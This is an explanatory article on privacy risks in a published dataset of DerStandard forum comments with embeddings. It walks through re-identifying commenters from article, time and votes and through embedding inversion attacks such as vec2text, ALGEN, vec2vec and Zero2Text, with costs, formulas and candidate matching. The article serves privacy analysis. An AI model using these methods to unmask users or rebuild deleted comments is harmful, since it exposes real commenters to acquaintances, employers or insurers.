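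But the effort depends on the target. Matching the whole forum would mean collecting hundreds of thousands of pages again. Fraxanet's team did this with standard tools, and their repository includes example scripts for collecting discussions and votes, although the site may have changed since. A program could also do the comparing, so calling the work "manual" is too optimistic. Finding a single person takes far less work. The colleague knows one comment, so he only has to look at one article and one file. The effort required therefore protects the forum's users as a group much better than it protects any one of them from an acquaintance, an employer or a former partner, who are also the people most likely to know that user's alias.

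Publishing the dataset also reduces the effort an attacker needs. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) point out that releasing a network is risky even when anyone could have collected it from public pages, because the release helps attackers who lack the resources to collect it themselves. Before this dataset was published, someone who wanted to know how a user had voted over ten years would have had to search the whole site for her votes.

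Terms of use may not stop an attacker, as Narayanan and Shmatikov noted in their Netflix study. They compared only a few dozen IMDb users themselves because IMDb's terms restricted automated collection, so the study did not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could have found in the Netflix data.

The team could ethically measure the re-identification risk for DerStandard by recruiting volunteers from the forum and asking each for their alias and permission. Independent researchers could then try to find the volunteers' hashes, first using article and time, then using votes alone. The share of volunteers found correctly and the share of wrong matches would be better evidence of the risk than any assurance about the hash.

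## How can text be rebuilt from an embedding?

Someone who links a DerStandard account to an alias through article numbers, times and votes doesn't need the embeddings to read comments that are still on the website. The embeddings matter most for comments that users or moderators have removed.

### A search with feedback

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text, exactly or roughly, from its embedding. As with a hash, nobody has to run the function backwards. The attacker looks for a text whose own embedding comes as close as possible to the published one:

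x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the published embedding, φ(x) is the encoder's embedding of a candidate text x, and x̂ is the candidate whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to e. If that similarity reaches 1, the attacker has almost certainly found the original text, provided that different texts almost never share an embedding.

There are too many possible texts to try them all. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 32 tokens make about 25 English words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of that length, compared with 22 million possible numbers in the New York taxi case.

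Unlike a hash, an embedding also lets an attacker measure how close a wrong guess is. Suppose a deleted comment said that a hospital had postponed a hip operation. The embedding of a guess about football would have a low similarity score with the comment's embedding. A guess about hospital waiting lists would score higher, and one about a postponed knee operation higher still. The attacker can keep whatever raised the score and change the rest.

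### Does a comment fit into 896 numbers?

The search can only find the exact words if the embedding contains enough information to single them out. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give a simple upper limit on the number of tokens L that a list of numbers can hold:

L ≤ d × b / log₂ V

Here d is the number of values in the embedding, b is the number of bits used for each, and V is the vocabulary size. A DerStandard embedding has 896 values, or 14,336 bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so 32 tokens take about 480 bits. By this measure, the embedding has room for more than 950 tokens.

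Real text takes up even less room, because a language model can predict much of it. In experiments by Kuratov's team, about 4,900 bits were enough for a language model to reproduce 1,568-token passages from books, or about 3 bits per token. At that rate, 32 tokens would need about 100 bits. Short comments are harder to predict than long passages from novels, but an embedding has room for far more than 100 bits.

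Even if an embedding has room for a text's exact words, an encoder could discard them while still placing similar texts close together. Instead of using an ordinary encoder, Kuratov and colleagues started with a blank vector for each text and adjusted it until a language model reproduced that text. This proves that a suitable vector exists, but not that an encoder would produce it. Even these custom-made vectors used little of their capacity. With the smallest Llama model tested, a vector of 32,768 bits carried about 2,100 bits of information about the text.

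Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that such vectors often work by brittle steering, pushing the language model to produce one particular sequence without storing its meaning in a form the model can use for anything else. The usual test of accuracy gives the model the correct preceding tokens before it predicts each new one. When the model had to write the whole text by itself, accuracy fell in some tests from 99% to below 1%, because a mistake in the first or second token often spoiled everything after it.

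In theory, an embedding might not keep enough information to recover the exact text. In The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell, points out that a neural network can't add information to its input, and that many of its layers destroy some. For example, one common operation replaces every negative number with zero. If two texts had the same embedding, no attacker could tell which one was the original.

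Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that a language model as a whole gives different texts different internal representations, even though a single layer may map different numbers to the same result. In billions of tests on six language models, they found no two inputs with the same representation, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input from these representations. However, their proof concerns the full sequence of internal vectors, one for each token. Encoders usually combine that sequence into a single vector, often by averaging, and DerStandard's dataset contains only the single vector. Experiments are needed to show whether the text can still be recovered after this step.

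### How vec2text works

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that short texts often do survive word for word. Their method, vec2text, requires an attacker to be able to run the encoder on texts of his choice, but he doesn't need to see inside it. It has two stages of training and then a search:

1. **Make training pairs.** The researchers took 5 million passages from Wikipedia, cut each to 32 tokens and computed its embedding with GTR-base, a freely available encoder.
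2. **Train a model to make a first guess.** This model, the inverter, receives an embedding and learns to write the text it came from.
3. **Embed the guess.** The encoder computes an embedding for the guessed text, which shows how far the guess is from the target.
4. **Train a second model to improve the guess.** This model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It learns to write the original text.
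5. **Repeat.** During an attack, the program embeds each corrected text and gives it back to the corrector, for up to 50 rounds.

The corrector is a language model, so its input must be a sequence of tokens rather than one long list of numbers. A small extra network converts each of the three lists (the target, the guess and the difference) into 16 token-like vectors, and the program places these 48 vectors before the words of the guess.

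One example in the paper starts from a sentence about a German painter and glass artist that gives his date and place of birth. The first guess has the right name and nationality but the wrong birthday, year and town, and its similarity to the target is 0.85. The second has the right month and year but the wrong day and town (0.99). The third has every fact right and lacks only a comma. The embedding was precise enough for the fourth guess to restore the comma and match the original exactly (1.00).

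Most of the improvement depends on re-embedding the guesses. In a separate test, a corrector that received the embedding of each guess recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while one that received only the target embedding and the words of the guess recovered 4.2%. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered, since the program recovered half of the texts within 20 rounds even when it started from random tokens.

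Following only the best correction in each round can reach a point where no small change brings the text's embedding closer to the target. Vec2text therefore uses a beam search, which keeps several guesses at once. With eight guesses, the corrector writes eight new versions of each, the encoder embeds all 64, and the program keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to the target. The table shows how many texts of about 32 tokens vec2text recovered exactly.

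| Stage | Wikipedia text, GTR-base | Web passages, OpenAI's ada-002 |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0% | 0% |
| After 1 correction | 0% | 5.2% |
| After 20 corrections | 40.2% | 15.0% |
| After 50 corrections | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| After 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0% | 60.9% |

Thirty extra rounds barely helped, but a wider search more than doubled the exact-match rate for GTR-base and quadrupled it for OpenAI's encoder. The embeddings were the same throughout, so the texts missed at the 40% rate were already recoverable. An exact-match rate is therefore a minimum for what an embedding reveals. The researchers tried at most 50 rounds and a beam width of eight, and they expected further searching to recover more.

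Morris and colleagues' results also suggest that collisions, where different texts have nearly the same embedding, are rare. Earlier researchers had deliberately constructed texts with similar embeddings and no words in common, but Morris and colleagues found no sign that such pairs interfered with reconstruction. When a guess's embedding was very close to the target, its wording was nearly always close to the original text.

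### What the 92% does and doesn't cover

The 92% exact-match rate is the historical starting point for research on inversion. Earlier methods, which the team ran for comparison, recovered about half of the words in a text and never reproduced a whole text exactly. But the conditions for the 92% were favourable, since the texts were short, the test passages came from the same kind of source as the training passages, and the attacker knew which encoder was used. With passages averaging 81 tokens and OpenAI's encoder, the rate fell to 8%.

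To test Vec2text on text unlike its Wikipedia training data, Morris's team used hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database. The database contains no real names, so they used a version in which other researchers had inserted invented ones. They cut the notes to 32 tokens and kept only those that contained a name. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly and the full name in 89%. One failed reconstruction got the patient's first name right and two letters of the surname wrong, but still correctly described an infant on a breathing tube.

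The 89% figure is more worrying for privacy, because a reconstruction can get most of the grammar wrong and still reveal who a text is about and what is wrong with them. On a newspaper forum, an attacker might similarly recover the name of a commenter's employer but not her complaint about it.

Others have since repeated the experiments. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* measures rough similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. After one correction, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports a BLEU score of 49.4 for Wikipedia text, against 50.7 in the original, and 40.8 for OpenAI's encoder, against 44.1. These scores are close enough to make a fluke or a programming error unlikely. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026) applies vec2text to newer commercial encoders. It says its results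 should not be treated as a replication of the 92%, because it used different texts and search settings, and that results with vec2text alone can't show which encoders would best resist other attacks.

Vec2text is inexpensive to train. The slowest model took about two days on four graphics cards. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens with OpenAI's service would cost $35 at 2023 prices. DerStandard's encoder is free to download, so an attacker would pay only for computing time. Fraxanet and colleagues encoded 75.6 million comments, about 15 times as many texts as the 5 million in that calculation.

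Attacking the whole archive would take longer. With a beam of eight and 50 rounds, vec2text would need up to 3,200 times as much encoding as it took to create the dataset. Twenty rounds without a beam would need 20 times as much. In both cases the corrector also has to generate every guess, which adds a good deal of computing. An attacker could run the shorter search on everything and use the longer one only on comments that looked interesting.

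Vec2text had reconstructed short texts verbatim from ordinary 768-number sentence embeddings two years before Fraxanet's team wrote that nobody had done so at scale. Their claim can therefore only rest on the scale, the length of the texts or the choice of encoder. None of the experiments with vec2text or its main successors used KaLM, the encoder behind the DerStandard embeddings, and an attacker would have to train a new inverter and corrector for it. But KaLM was not designed to resist inversion, and there is no evident reason why it would.

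### Working from a thousand known pairs

Vec2text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings. These pairs are easy to get when the encoder is public, but a company may keep its encoder private, and a thief may have only the company's embeddings and a few of the original texts. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) describes an attack designed for that situation.

The attacker first trains a model to turn embeddings from his own encoder back into text, using 150,000 public texts. He then needs a way to convert the stolen embeddings into the form that his encoder would have produced. Chen and colleagues do this with a single table of numbers, a matrix W, which they choose to make the total squared error on the known pairs as small as possible:

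W = (Eᵥᵀ Eᵥ)⁻¹ Eᵥᵀ Eₐ

Each row of Eᵥ is the stolen embedding of a known text, and the matching row of Eₐ is the attacker's own embedding of that text. The formula is ordinary least squares, the method that fits a straight line to points on a graph.

An example with two numbers per embedding shows why a few pairs of known texts and stolen embeddings can be enough. Suppose one known text has the stolen embedding (1, 0), and the attacker's encoder gives it (0, 1). A second has the stolen embedding (0, 1), and the attacker's encoder gives it (−1, 0). If the relation between the encoders is linear, these two pairs determine it. A stolen embedding (3, 4) for an unknown text must then become 3 × (0, 1) + 4 × (−1, 0), or (−4, 3), which the attacker can feed to his own model. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the relation between real encoders is only roughly linear, so the attack needs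 more pairs and makes more errors.

Chen's team measured success with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. With 1,000 known pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on six encoders, including two from OpenAI. Vec2text, trained on the same pairs, scored below 20. ALGEN's ceiling was 54, its score on embeddings from the attacker's own encoder, so converting embeddings from the other encoders lost only 8 to 16 points. Most of the errors came from the model that wrote the text.

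The paper also calls an attack using a single known pair partly successful, with a ROUGE-L score of about 10. That is generous, since random vectors scored 7. With about 30 pairs, the score passed 20, which is more convincing evidence of leakage.

ALGEN's ability to work from few leaked documents makes little difference for DerStandard, because its encoder is public and an attacker can use it to embed any text. The attack matters more to organisations that hope to protect embeddings by keeping the encoder private, because a thousand leaked documents may undo much of that protection.

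### Translating without any pairs

Text may be recoverable from embeddings even if the encoder is secret and no texts have leaked. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has many embeddings and knows nothing about the encoder or the texts except that the texts are in English. Their method, vec2vec, translates these embeddings into those of an encoder the attacker has.

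Matching two encoders relies on different encoders arranging texts in similar ways. Any good encoder puts two comments about football near each other and both far from a comment about pensions, even if the numbers look completely different from one encoder to the next. Matching them is a bit like lining up two maps of the same country when one is upside down and has no place names. Each town can still be identified from the pattern of distances between towns.

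Vec2vec learns the translation by training neural networks to meet four conditions at once:

- A second set of networks, trained to spot fakes, can't distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- Converting an embedding into a shared intermediate form and back again returns the original.
- Translating an embedding to the other encoder's form and back again also returns the original.
- Two texts that were similar before translation are equally similar afterwards.

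The researchers trained vec2vec on a million embeddings from each of two encoders, using different texts for each encoder. They then translated embeddings of new texts from one encoder's format to the other's and checked whether each result was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For text like the training data, it was closer in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. For most pairs, the results on tweets were nearly as good. On medical records, the results ranged from 1% to 100% and were best when both encoders were based on the same language model.

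A small dataset protects against this attack better than a large one. Jha's team tested one pair of encoders with fewer unknown embeddings, and the translation found the right match only 1% of the time with 10,000 embeddings but 81% of the time with 50,000. DerStandard's dataset has far more embeddings than the attack needs. The attack's training is also unstable, so the team had to start it several times and keep the best run.

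Jha and colleagues used an existing inversion method, ZSinvert, to turn the translated embeddings of 50 emails into text. The emails came from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose internal mail is public. For the best pairs of encoders, the output revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails, according to GPT-4o, the language model used to judge the results. The reconstructions were loose. For example, an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval became a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. Because the sample was only 50 emails, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

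So hiding the encoder gives weaker protection than one might expect, at least for large releases, and the encoder may also be hard to keep secret. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) showed in *Embedding Inference Attack* how to identify which of several candidate encoders a search system uses, by comparing the documents each one finds. When the embeddings themselves are published, a commenter who recognises her own row and has kept her text could more simply run it through popular encoders until one gave the published numbers.

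### Letting a language model guide the search

ZSinvert and Zero2Text require no training. Both use a ready-made language model to generate plausible text and the encoder to check how close each candidate's embedding is to the target. An attacker needs the target embedding and the ability to run the encoder, but doesn't need to collect texts and their embeddings in advance.

ZSinvert (2025) begins with a rough guess written by the language model. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, the program then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects the guess, favouring versions whose embeddings are closer to the target at every step. Its developers reported leakage above 80% on Enron emails, meaning that more than 80% of the reconstructions revealed information from the email. This figure isn't comparable with vec2text's 92%, which counts only texts with every token right. A reconstruction that correctly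 reported a meeting about layoffs but used none of the original phrasing would count as a leak for ZSinvert and as a failure for vec2text.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, assume that the attacker has to pay for each use of the encoder, so their method tries to use it sparingly. It builds the text one token at a time:

1. A small language model proposes many possible next tokens.
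2. The attacker's own encoder embeds the resulting partial sentences, and a matrix W turns these into estimates of the embeddings that the target encoder would give.
3. The program sends only the most promising sentences to the target encoder and receives their true embeddings.
4. It uses the true embeddings to improve W, then scores all the sentences again, for both their fluency and their closeness to the target.
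5. It keeps the ten best and moves on to the next token, up to 32.

The fourth step uses ridge regression, which chooses W to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖eᵢW − ẽᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here eᵢ is the attacker's own embedding of a sentence and ẽᵢ is the true one from the target encoder. The first part of the sum penalises bad estimates, as in ALGEN. The second part, which makes this ridge regression, penalises large numbers in W, and λ sets how strongly. The program needs this second penalty because it has only 150 true embeddings after the first token, each with hundreds of numbers. Without it, many matrices would fit those 150 examples perfectly and still give very inaccurate estimates for the next sentence. ALGEN computes one matrix for all the stolen embeddings, while Zero2Text computes a new one for each text it attacks.

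Zero2Text scored between 19 and 26 on ROUGE-L for web passages, using about 2,180 encoder queries per text. It recovered the name, purpose and industry from a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for heating and ventilation systems, but its wording differed from the original. Kim's team published no exact-match rate.

In the paper's headline comparison, against one of OpenAI's encoders, Zero2Text scored 6.4 times as high as vec2text on BLEU-2, a score based on single words and pairs of words. But Kim and colleagues trained vec2text on only 1,000 texts paired with their embeddings, when Morris's team had used 5 million, so it unsurprisingly produced gibberish. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can make only a few thousand queries. It is much less relevant to a dataset whose encoder anyone can download, because an attacker can then generate all the training data vec2text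 needs. Against GTR-base, fully trained vec2text produced texts with an average similarity of 0.99 to the target, compared with 0.75 for Zero2Text, although the two teams used different test passages.

ALGEN also did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. Its ROUGE-L score was 15 instead of 41, with the same OpenAI encoder and the same number of pairs. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in subject matter, because they took ALGEN's known pairs from one collection and the test passages from another. If they are right, an attacker whose known pairs came from a thousand leaked invoices would have trouble rebuilding a company's medical files from their embeddings.

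### Filling in all the words at once

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that starts with 32 blanks. A model uses the embedding to predict a word for every blank at once, then revises the predictions over several passes. In one version, it blanks out the 5% of words with the lowest confidence scores after each pass and predicts them again. The embedding adjusts how strongly each layer of the model amplifies or shifts its internal signals.

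To train the model, Xiao took 2 million web texts, computed their embeddings, hid random parts of each text and had the model fill in the gaps. The attack itself takes eight passes through the model. Xiao describes it as needing no access to the encoder, but that is true only after training, because the encoder is needed to compute the 2 million embeddings. In DerStandard's case, computing them would be easy. Once trained, such a model could work through a large archive with far less computation than vec2text, which has to embed thousands of guesses for each comment.

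So far, however, it is much less accurate. The model got 81.3% of tokens right for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an encoder built, like KaLM, on a Qwen language model. But this was on texts the model had already seen in training, and Xiao warns against reading the figure as performance on new ones. The highest rate of exact matches was 13.1%.

Token accuracy would be a poor guide to exact recovery even if it were measured on new texts. If each of 32 tokens had an independent 81.3% chance of being right, all 32 would be right in only about one in 750 texts. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, so some texts are recovered perfectly and others are badly garbled. Even so, the two measures can differ widely.

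Xiao attributes the gap to the lack of feedback. Vec2text checks each guess against the target embedding and corrects it, while the diffusion model doesn't check whether its text would produce the right embedding. Xiao suggests adding a light correction step, perhaps using an imitation of the encoder that takes little compute. An attacker targeting the DerStandard data could use the real encoder, and could give the diffusion model's output to vec2text's corrector as a first guess. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. It might save time more than it improved accuracy, since vec2text does about as well when it starts from random tokens.

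### The attacks compared

The results in this table come from different texts, encoders and measures, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. All the attacks except vec2vec need either the encoder or some texts paired with their embeddings. Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked embeddings, but its least-squares step also needs the matching texts.

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the embedding | Main cost | Main result |
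|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | The encoder and millions of texts to train on | Up to two days of training on four graphics cards, then up to 3,200 encoder runs per text | 92% exact match on 32-token Wikipedia passages |
| ALGEN (2025) | Up to 1,000 texts with their embeddings, and 150,000 public texts | Training one text-writing model, then one matrix calculation for each new encoder | ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 |
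| vec2vec (2025) | At least 50,000 or so embeddings from the same encoder, and any other encoder | Several attempts at an unstable training process | Some information from up to 80% of 50 emails, with ZSinvert's help |
| ZSinvert (2025) | The encoder and a language model | Many encoder runs per text, no training | Some information from over 80% of Enron emails |
| Zero2Text (2026) | The encoder, a second encoder and a language model | About 2,180 encoder runs per text, no training | ROUGE-L of 19 to 26 on web passages |
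| Masked diffusion (2026) | 2 million texts with their embeddings | Training a model for each encoder, then eight passes per text | 13.1% exact match at best |

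## What does the embedding of an ordinary comment reveal?

Researchers have tested inversion attacks mostly on English text such as Wikipedia passages and company emails. A DerStandard comment is usually in German, may be two words or several hundred characters long, and often answers another comment. How much its embedding reveals also depends on who examines it. A colleague who has already read the comment only has to recognise it, which is much easier than reconstructing it from the embedding alone, as a stranger must.

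### One-line comments

The most useful figures for short texts come from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* The two researchers trained vec2text separately for three encoders, on about 8.8 million web passages, and then attacked the embeddings of 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, roughly one line of a comment. Their check for exact matches ignored capitalization and stray spaces.

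| Texts of 60 to 80 characters | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions to an AI model | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The general instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

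Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. The search was short, with at most five corrections per text and one guess at a time. Vec2text originally recovered 92% of passages from embeddings made by the GTR-base encoder, using up to 50 rounds of correction and eight guesses at once on text like its training data. An attacker who searched longer could therefore probably recover more than the table shows. Five corrections take about five runs of the encoder, so processing all 75.6 million DerStandard comments this way would take roughly five times the encoding that went into the dataset, plus the work of generating the guesses.

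The 47.4% doesn't show that medical secrets are easier to recover from embeddings than other text. The researchers chose the health-related instructions by keyword, and they suspect that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" helped, since a language model can complete these with little information. Paraphrases of the same requests were harder to recover, which supports this explanation. The study also had no control, such as running the attack on the wrong text's embedding, to separate what the embedding revealed from what the model guessed.

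This distinction matters less to a commenter than it may seem, because an attacker can check any reconstruction, however the model produced it, by embedding it and comparing the result with the published embedding. An attacker who recovers a quarter of the short comments would therefore have a good idea which reconstructions are correct.

An attack can also recover some of the words without their order. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, trained a model to list the words in a sentence from its embedding. For one of the encoders they tested, ALBERT, 96% of the listed words were right, and the list covered 49% of the words in the sentence. When they trained the model on Wikipedia and tested it on books, the figures fell only to 93% and 44%. Many of the words were probably uninformative ones like "the" and "was", but "hospital" and "postponed" would be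 enough to show what the woman in Linz was complaining about.

Strings with no ordinary meaning, such as user names or number plates, may still be recoverable from a comment's embedding. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* tested similar strings, using passwords from a 2015 leak. One vec2text model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, while another recovered none. Each password was embedded on its own, and one in the middle of a sentence would probably be harder to recover.

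### Longer comments

Posts in the older One Million Posts corpus have up to 750 characters, or very roughly 200 tokens. Vec2text does much worse at that length. The researchers who repeated the vec2text experiments used OpenAI's ada-002 encoder, with 50 rounds and eight guesses at once, on 200 texts from each of several collections:

| Collection | Average length in tokens | BLEU, original study | BLEU, reproduction |
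|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M (tweets) | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-Fever (Wikipedia passages) | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia passages) | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| TREC-News (news articles) | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The collections differ in subject and style as well as length, so length alone can't explain every difference. Tweets are probably the closest to forum comments, but the two studies' results differ most on them. Exact matches fall faster than BLEU as passages get longer. The reproduction recovered 94.0% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR-base embeddings, but only 8.1% of passages averaging 81 tokens from ada-002 embeddings, though some of that gap may come from the change of encoder.

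Vec2text also works best on texts about as long as those it was trained on. The released model for ada-002, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of passages cut to 32 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* offers no clear explanation. The cutting may be partly responsible, because the same model did extremely well on Quora questions, which are even shorter but complete. Comments are complete too, so the Quora result may better indicate how well the model would recover short ones. An attacker could also train separate models for short and long comments.

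Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length more cleanly in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*. They took 5,000 Wikipedia texts of about 20 words and had GPT-4 extend them to about 40 and 80 words, so the subjects stayed the same. They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-1, which counts the single words two texts share. For one encoder, the score fell by more than 43% between the shortest and longest versions. The embedding had the same number of values at every length, so each value had to carry information about more words.

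The subject of a text survives longer than its wording. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, reconstructed text from the internal state of a language model at the last token it had read. This is not a sentence embedding, but it also squeezes a whole text into a single list of numbers. For Wikipedia passages, the ROUGE-1 score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to about 0.36 at 64. With a smaller model, it was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens. The topic score, another language model's judgment of whether the reconstruction had the right subject, was still at least 0.68 out of 1. (A check against human judges found that the model slightly overrated topic.)

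In one example, the attack reconstructed a passage about 18 films submitted for the foreign-language prize at the 37th Academy Awards as one about 14 films at the 80th. An attack on a long comment might similarly reveal that somebody is angry about a postponed operation but get the hospital, the body part and the number of postponements wrong. The wrong details would read as fluently as the right ones, and could harm the commenter if anybody believed them.

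Zhao and colleagues also ran the control that the tests on short texts lacked, pairing each internal state with an unrelated text. The results were far worse, so the language model was not just generating plausible Wikipedia passages.

### German comments

Nearly all these experiments were in English. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAGO*, attacked embeddings in seven languages, including German. Their method extends ALGEN, which uses a matrix W to convert stolen embeddings into a form that the attacker's own model can turn into text. An attacker with only a few known texts in one language gets a poor matrix, so LAGO computes the matrices for all the languages together, making this sum as small as possible:

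Σᵢ ½ (‖Eₐ,ᵢ − Eᵥ,ᵢ Wᵢ‖² + λ‖Wᵢ‖²)

For each language i, Eᵥ,ᵢ contains the stolen embeddings of the known texts and Eₐ,ᵢ contains the attacker's own embeddings of them. As in Zero2Text, the sum penalises bad conversions and large entries in each language's matrix. LAGO adds the condition that, for two similar languages, no entry in one matrix may differ from the same entry in the other by more than a small amount ε. Known texts in English and Dutch can then help the attacker find the matrix for German. If ε has no limit, the languages don't affect one another and the method is essentially ALGEN.

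The reconstructions were poor. LAGO, with a text-writing model trained on English and 1,000 known French texts, reached a ROUGE-L score of 12.5 for French, compared with about 25 for English. ALGEN alone reached 12.1. Random vectors scored 7 in ALGEN's own tests, which were in English. German reconstructions were better when the attacker had trained on English than on Spanish, which is consistent with the idea that the attack works better between similar languages.

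These results are weak evidence of how well German would protect DerStandard's commenters. Yu and colleagues studied an attacker with few known texts and a model trained in another language. DerStandard's encoder is public, so an attacker can embed and train on as much German text as they like, including the million comments from the same forum in One Million Posts. Zhu and colleagues found that their attack worked better on texts that resembled its training data, and that a further 1,000 original texts from the target collection improved it considerably.

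An attack on multilingual embeddings can also produce text in the wrong language. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, analysed this in earlier inversion experiments that covered 20 languages. For example, a German comment might be reconstructed partly in Dutch. The result would not match the original exactly, but an attacker who could read it might still learn what the comment was about.

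Long German compounds and the dialect in which some Austrians write could make the comments harder to reconstruct. A language model has to assemble a word such as *Hüftoperationstermin* (an appointment for a hip operation) from several tokens, and it may rarely have seen the dialect spellings. But unusual wording also makes a comment easier to recognise for someone who has already read it.

### Finding a comment whose text is known

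Suppose the woman's colleague saved her comment before she deleted it. He can put the text through the same encoder and look for the published embedding most similar to the result, without having to invert any embeddings. This method, called candidate matching, works because the encoder gives practically the same numbers for the same text each time, and because Fraxanet and colleagues name the exact version they used. The embedding therefore works like an unsalted hash of the comment, which anyone who has the text can recompute.

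Here is how the search might look, with invented similarities. The colleague sees only the last column.

| Comment in the dataset | What it said | Similarity to his text |
|---|---|---|
| A | "My hip operation has been postponed for the third time" | 1.00 |
| B | The same, but with "knee" for "hip" | 0.97 |
| C | A complaint about hospital waiting lists | 0.70 |
| D | A remark about a football match | 0.20 |

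Comment A is clearly the match. If he remembered the sentence only roughly, A's similarity might fall to 0.93, which would probably still be higher than C's and D's. But B might then score higher than A, so near-duplicates are a problem for someone who relies on memory.

Even the right text might not score exactly 1, because different processors round numbers slightly differently, and the colleague might not know how the team cleaned the text or whether they embedded a comment's title together with its body. He could try it with and without the title. He could also search the whole archive in minutes on a desktop computer, since comparing one embedding with 75.6 million others takes about 68 billion multiplications. If he knows which article she commented on, he needs only about 129 comparisons on average.

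Generic replies are harder to trace to a writer. Suppose 5,000 comments say only "I agree". They all have the same embedding, so a match leads to 5,000 rows, and a random guess has a 1 in 5,000 chance of picking the right one. This protects the writer only from someone who doesn't know where she posted it. Spread over 586,942 articles, 5,000 such comments would average fewer than one per hundred articles, so anyone who knew the article could usually tell which comment was hers.

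An embedding does not protect the wording of a generic reply. A stranger could embed a million common short replies, look for matching rows, and learn exactly what those comments said without training an inversion model. The same kind of attack exposed the New York taxi numbers. Distinctive comments are much harder for a stranger to guess, although someone who already knows the wording can find them much more easily than generic ones.

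Candidate matching can also fill a gap in a text. If the colleague remembers everything except the name of the hospital, he can embed one version for each of 50 hospitals and see which comes closest to the released embedding. If he has the rest of the sentence right, the correct name should stand out.

The live website still shows the text of most comments, people save or quote others, and researchers have published some. Fraxanet and colleagues mention GERMS-AT, a collection of about 8,000 DerStandard comments that other researchers labelled for sexism and misogyny. A distinctive comment that is in both GERMS-AT and their dataset can be matched using its text from one and its embedding from the other, although they write that GERMS-AT has no metadata or identifiers that would allow linkage. A match would connect the comment's label to an account's whole record.

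Matching on article and time is usually simpler, but candidate matching would still work if the team rounded the timestamps or removed them.

### Personal facts in the text

An attacker might want only one fact from a comment, such as the writer's occupation. Zhu and colleagues tested a method that requires no training. They embedded a text and every possible answer, such as each occupation on a list, and chose the answer whose embedding was most similar to the text's. They also tested a method for attackers who can't get embeddings of single words from the target encoder. They reconstructed the text, then used another encoder to compare the reconstruction with the possible answers.

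| Fact | Source of the texts | Accuracy using the embedding directly | Best accuracy using a reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wikipedia biographies | 95% | 94% |
| Occupation | Wikipedia biographies | 95% | 94% |
| Date of birth | Wikipedia biographies | 74% | 76% |
| Criminal charge | US criminal cases | 72% | 53% |
| Blood pressure | Emergency department notes | 43% | 25% |

The method recovered broad categories much better than numbers. Its accuracy also depends on the number of possible answers, because choosing among ten is easier than choosing among a thousand. Biographies are an unusually easy test, because the first sentence normally gives the person's nationality and occupation, which forum comments rarely mention.

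The facts in this experiment were about the people the texts described, not the people who wrote them. "As a nurse, I see this every day" and "My neighbour is a nurse" both mention nursing, but only the first gives the writer's occupation. An embedding may not reliably distinguish the two.

Even an accurate method can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait it looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of the roughly 248,000 accounts, or 2,480, have mentioned having a particular illness. A program finds 80% of them (its recall) but also wrongly flags 5% of the other accounts. It would flag about 1,980 accounts correctly and 12,280 wrongly, so its precision would be only 14%. Being on the list would be poor evidence that someone had mentioned the illness, but an insurer or employer might use it anyway.

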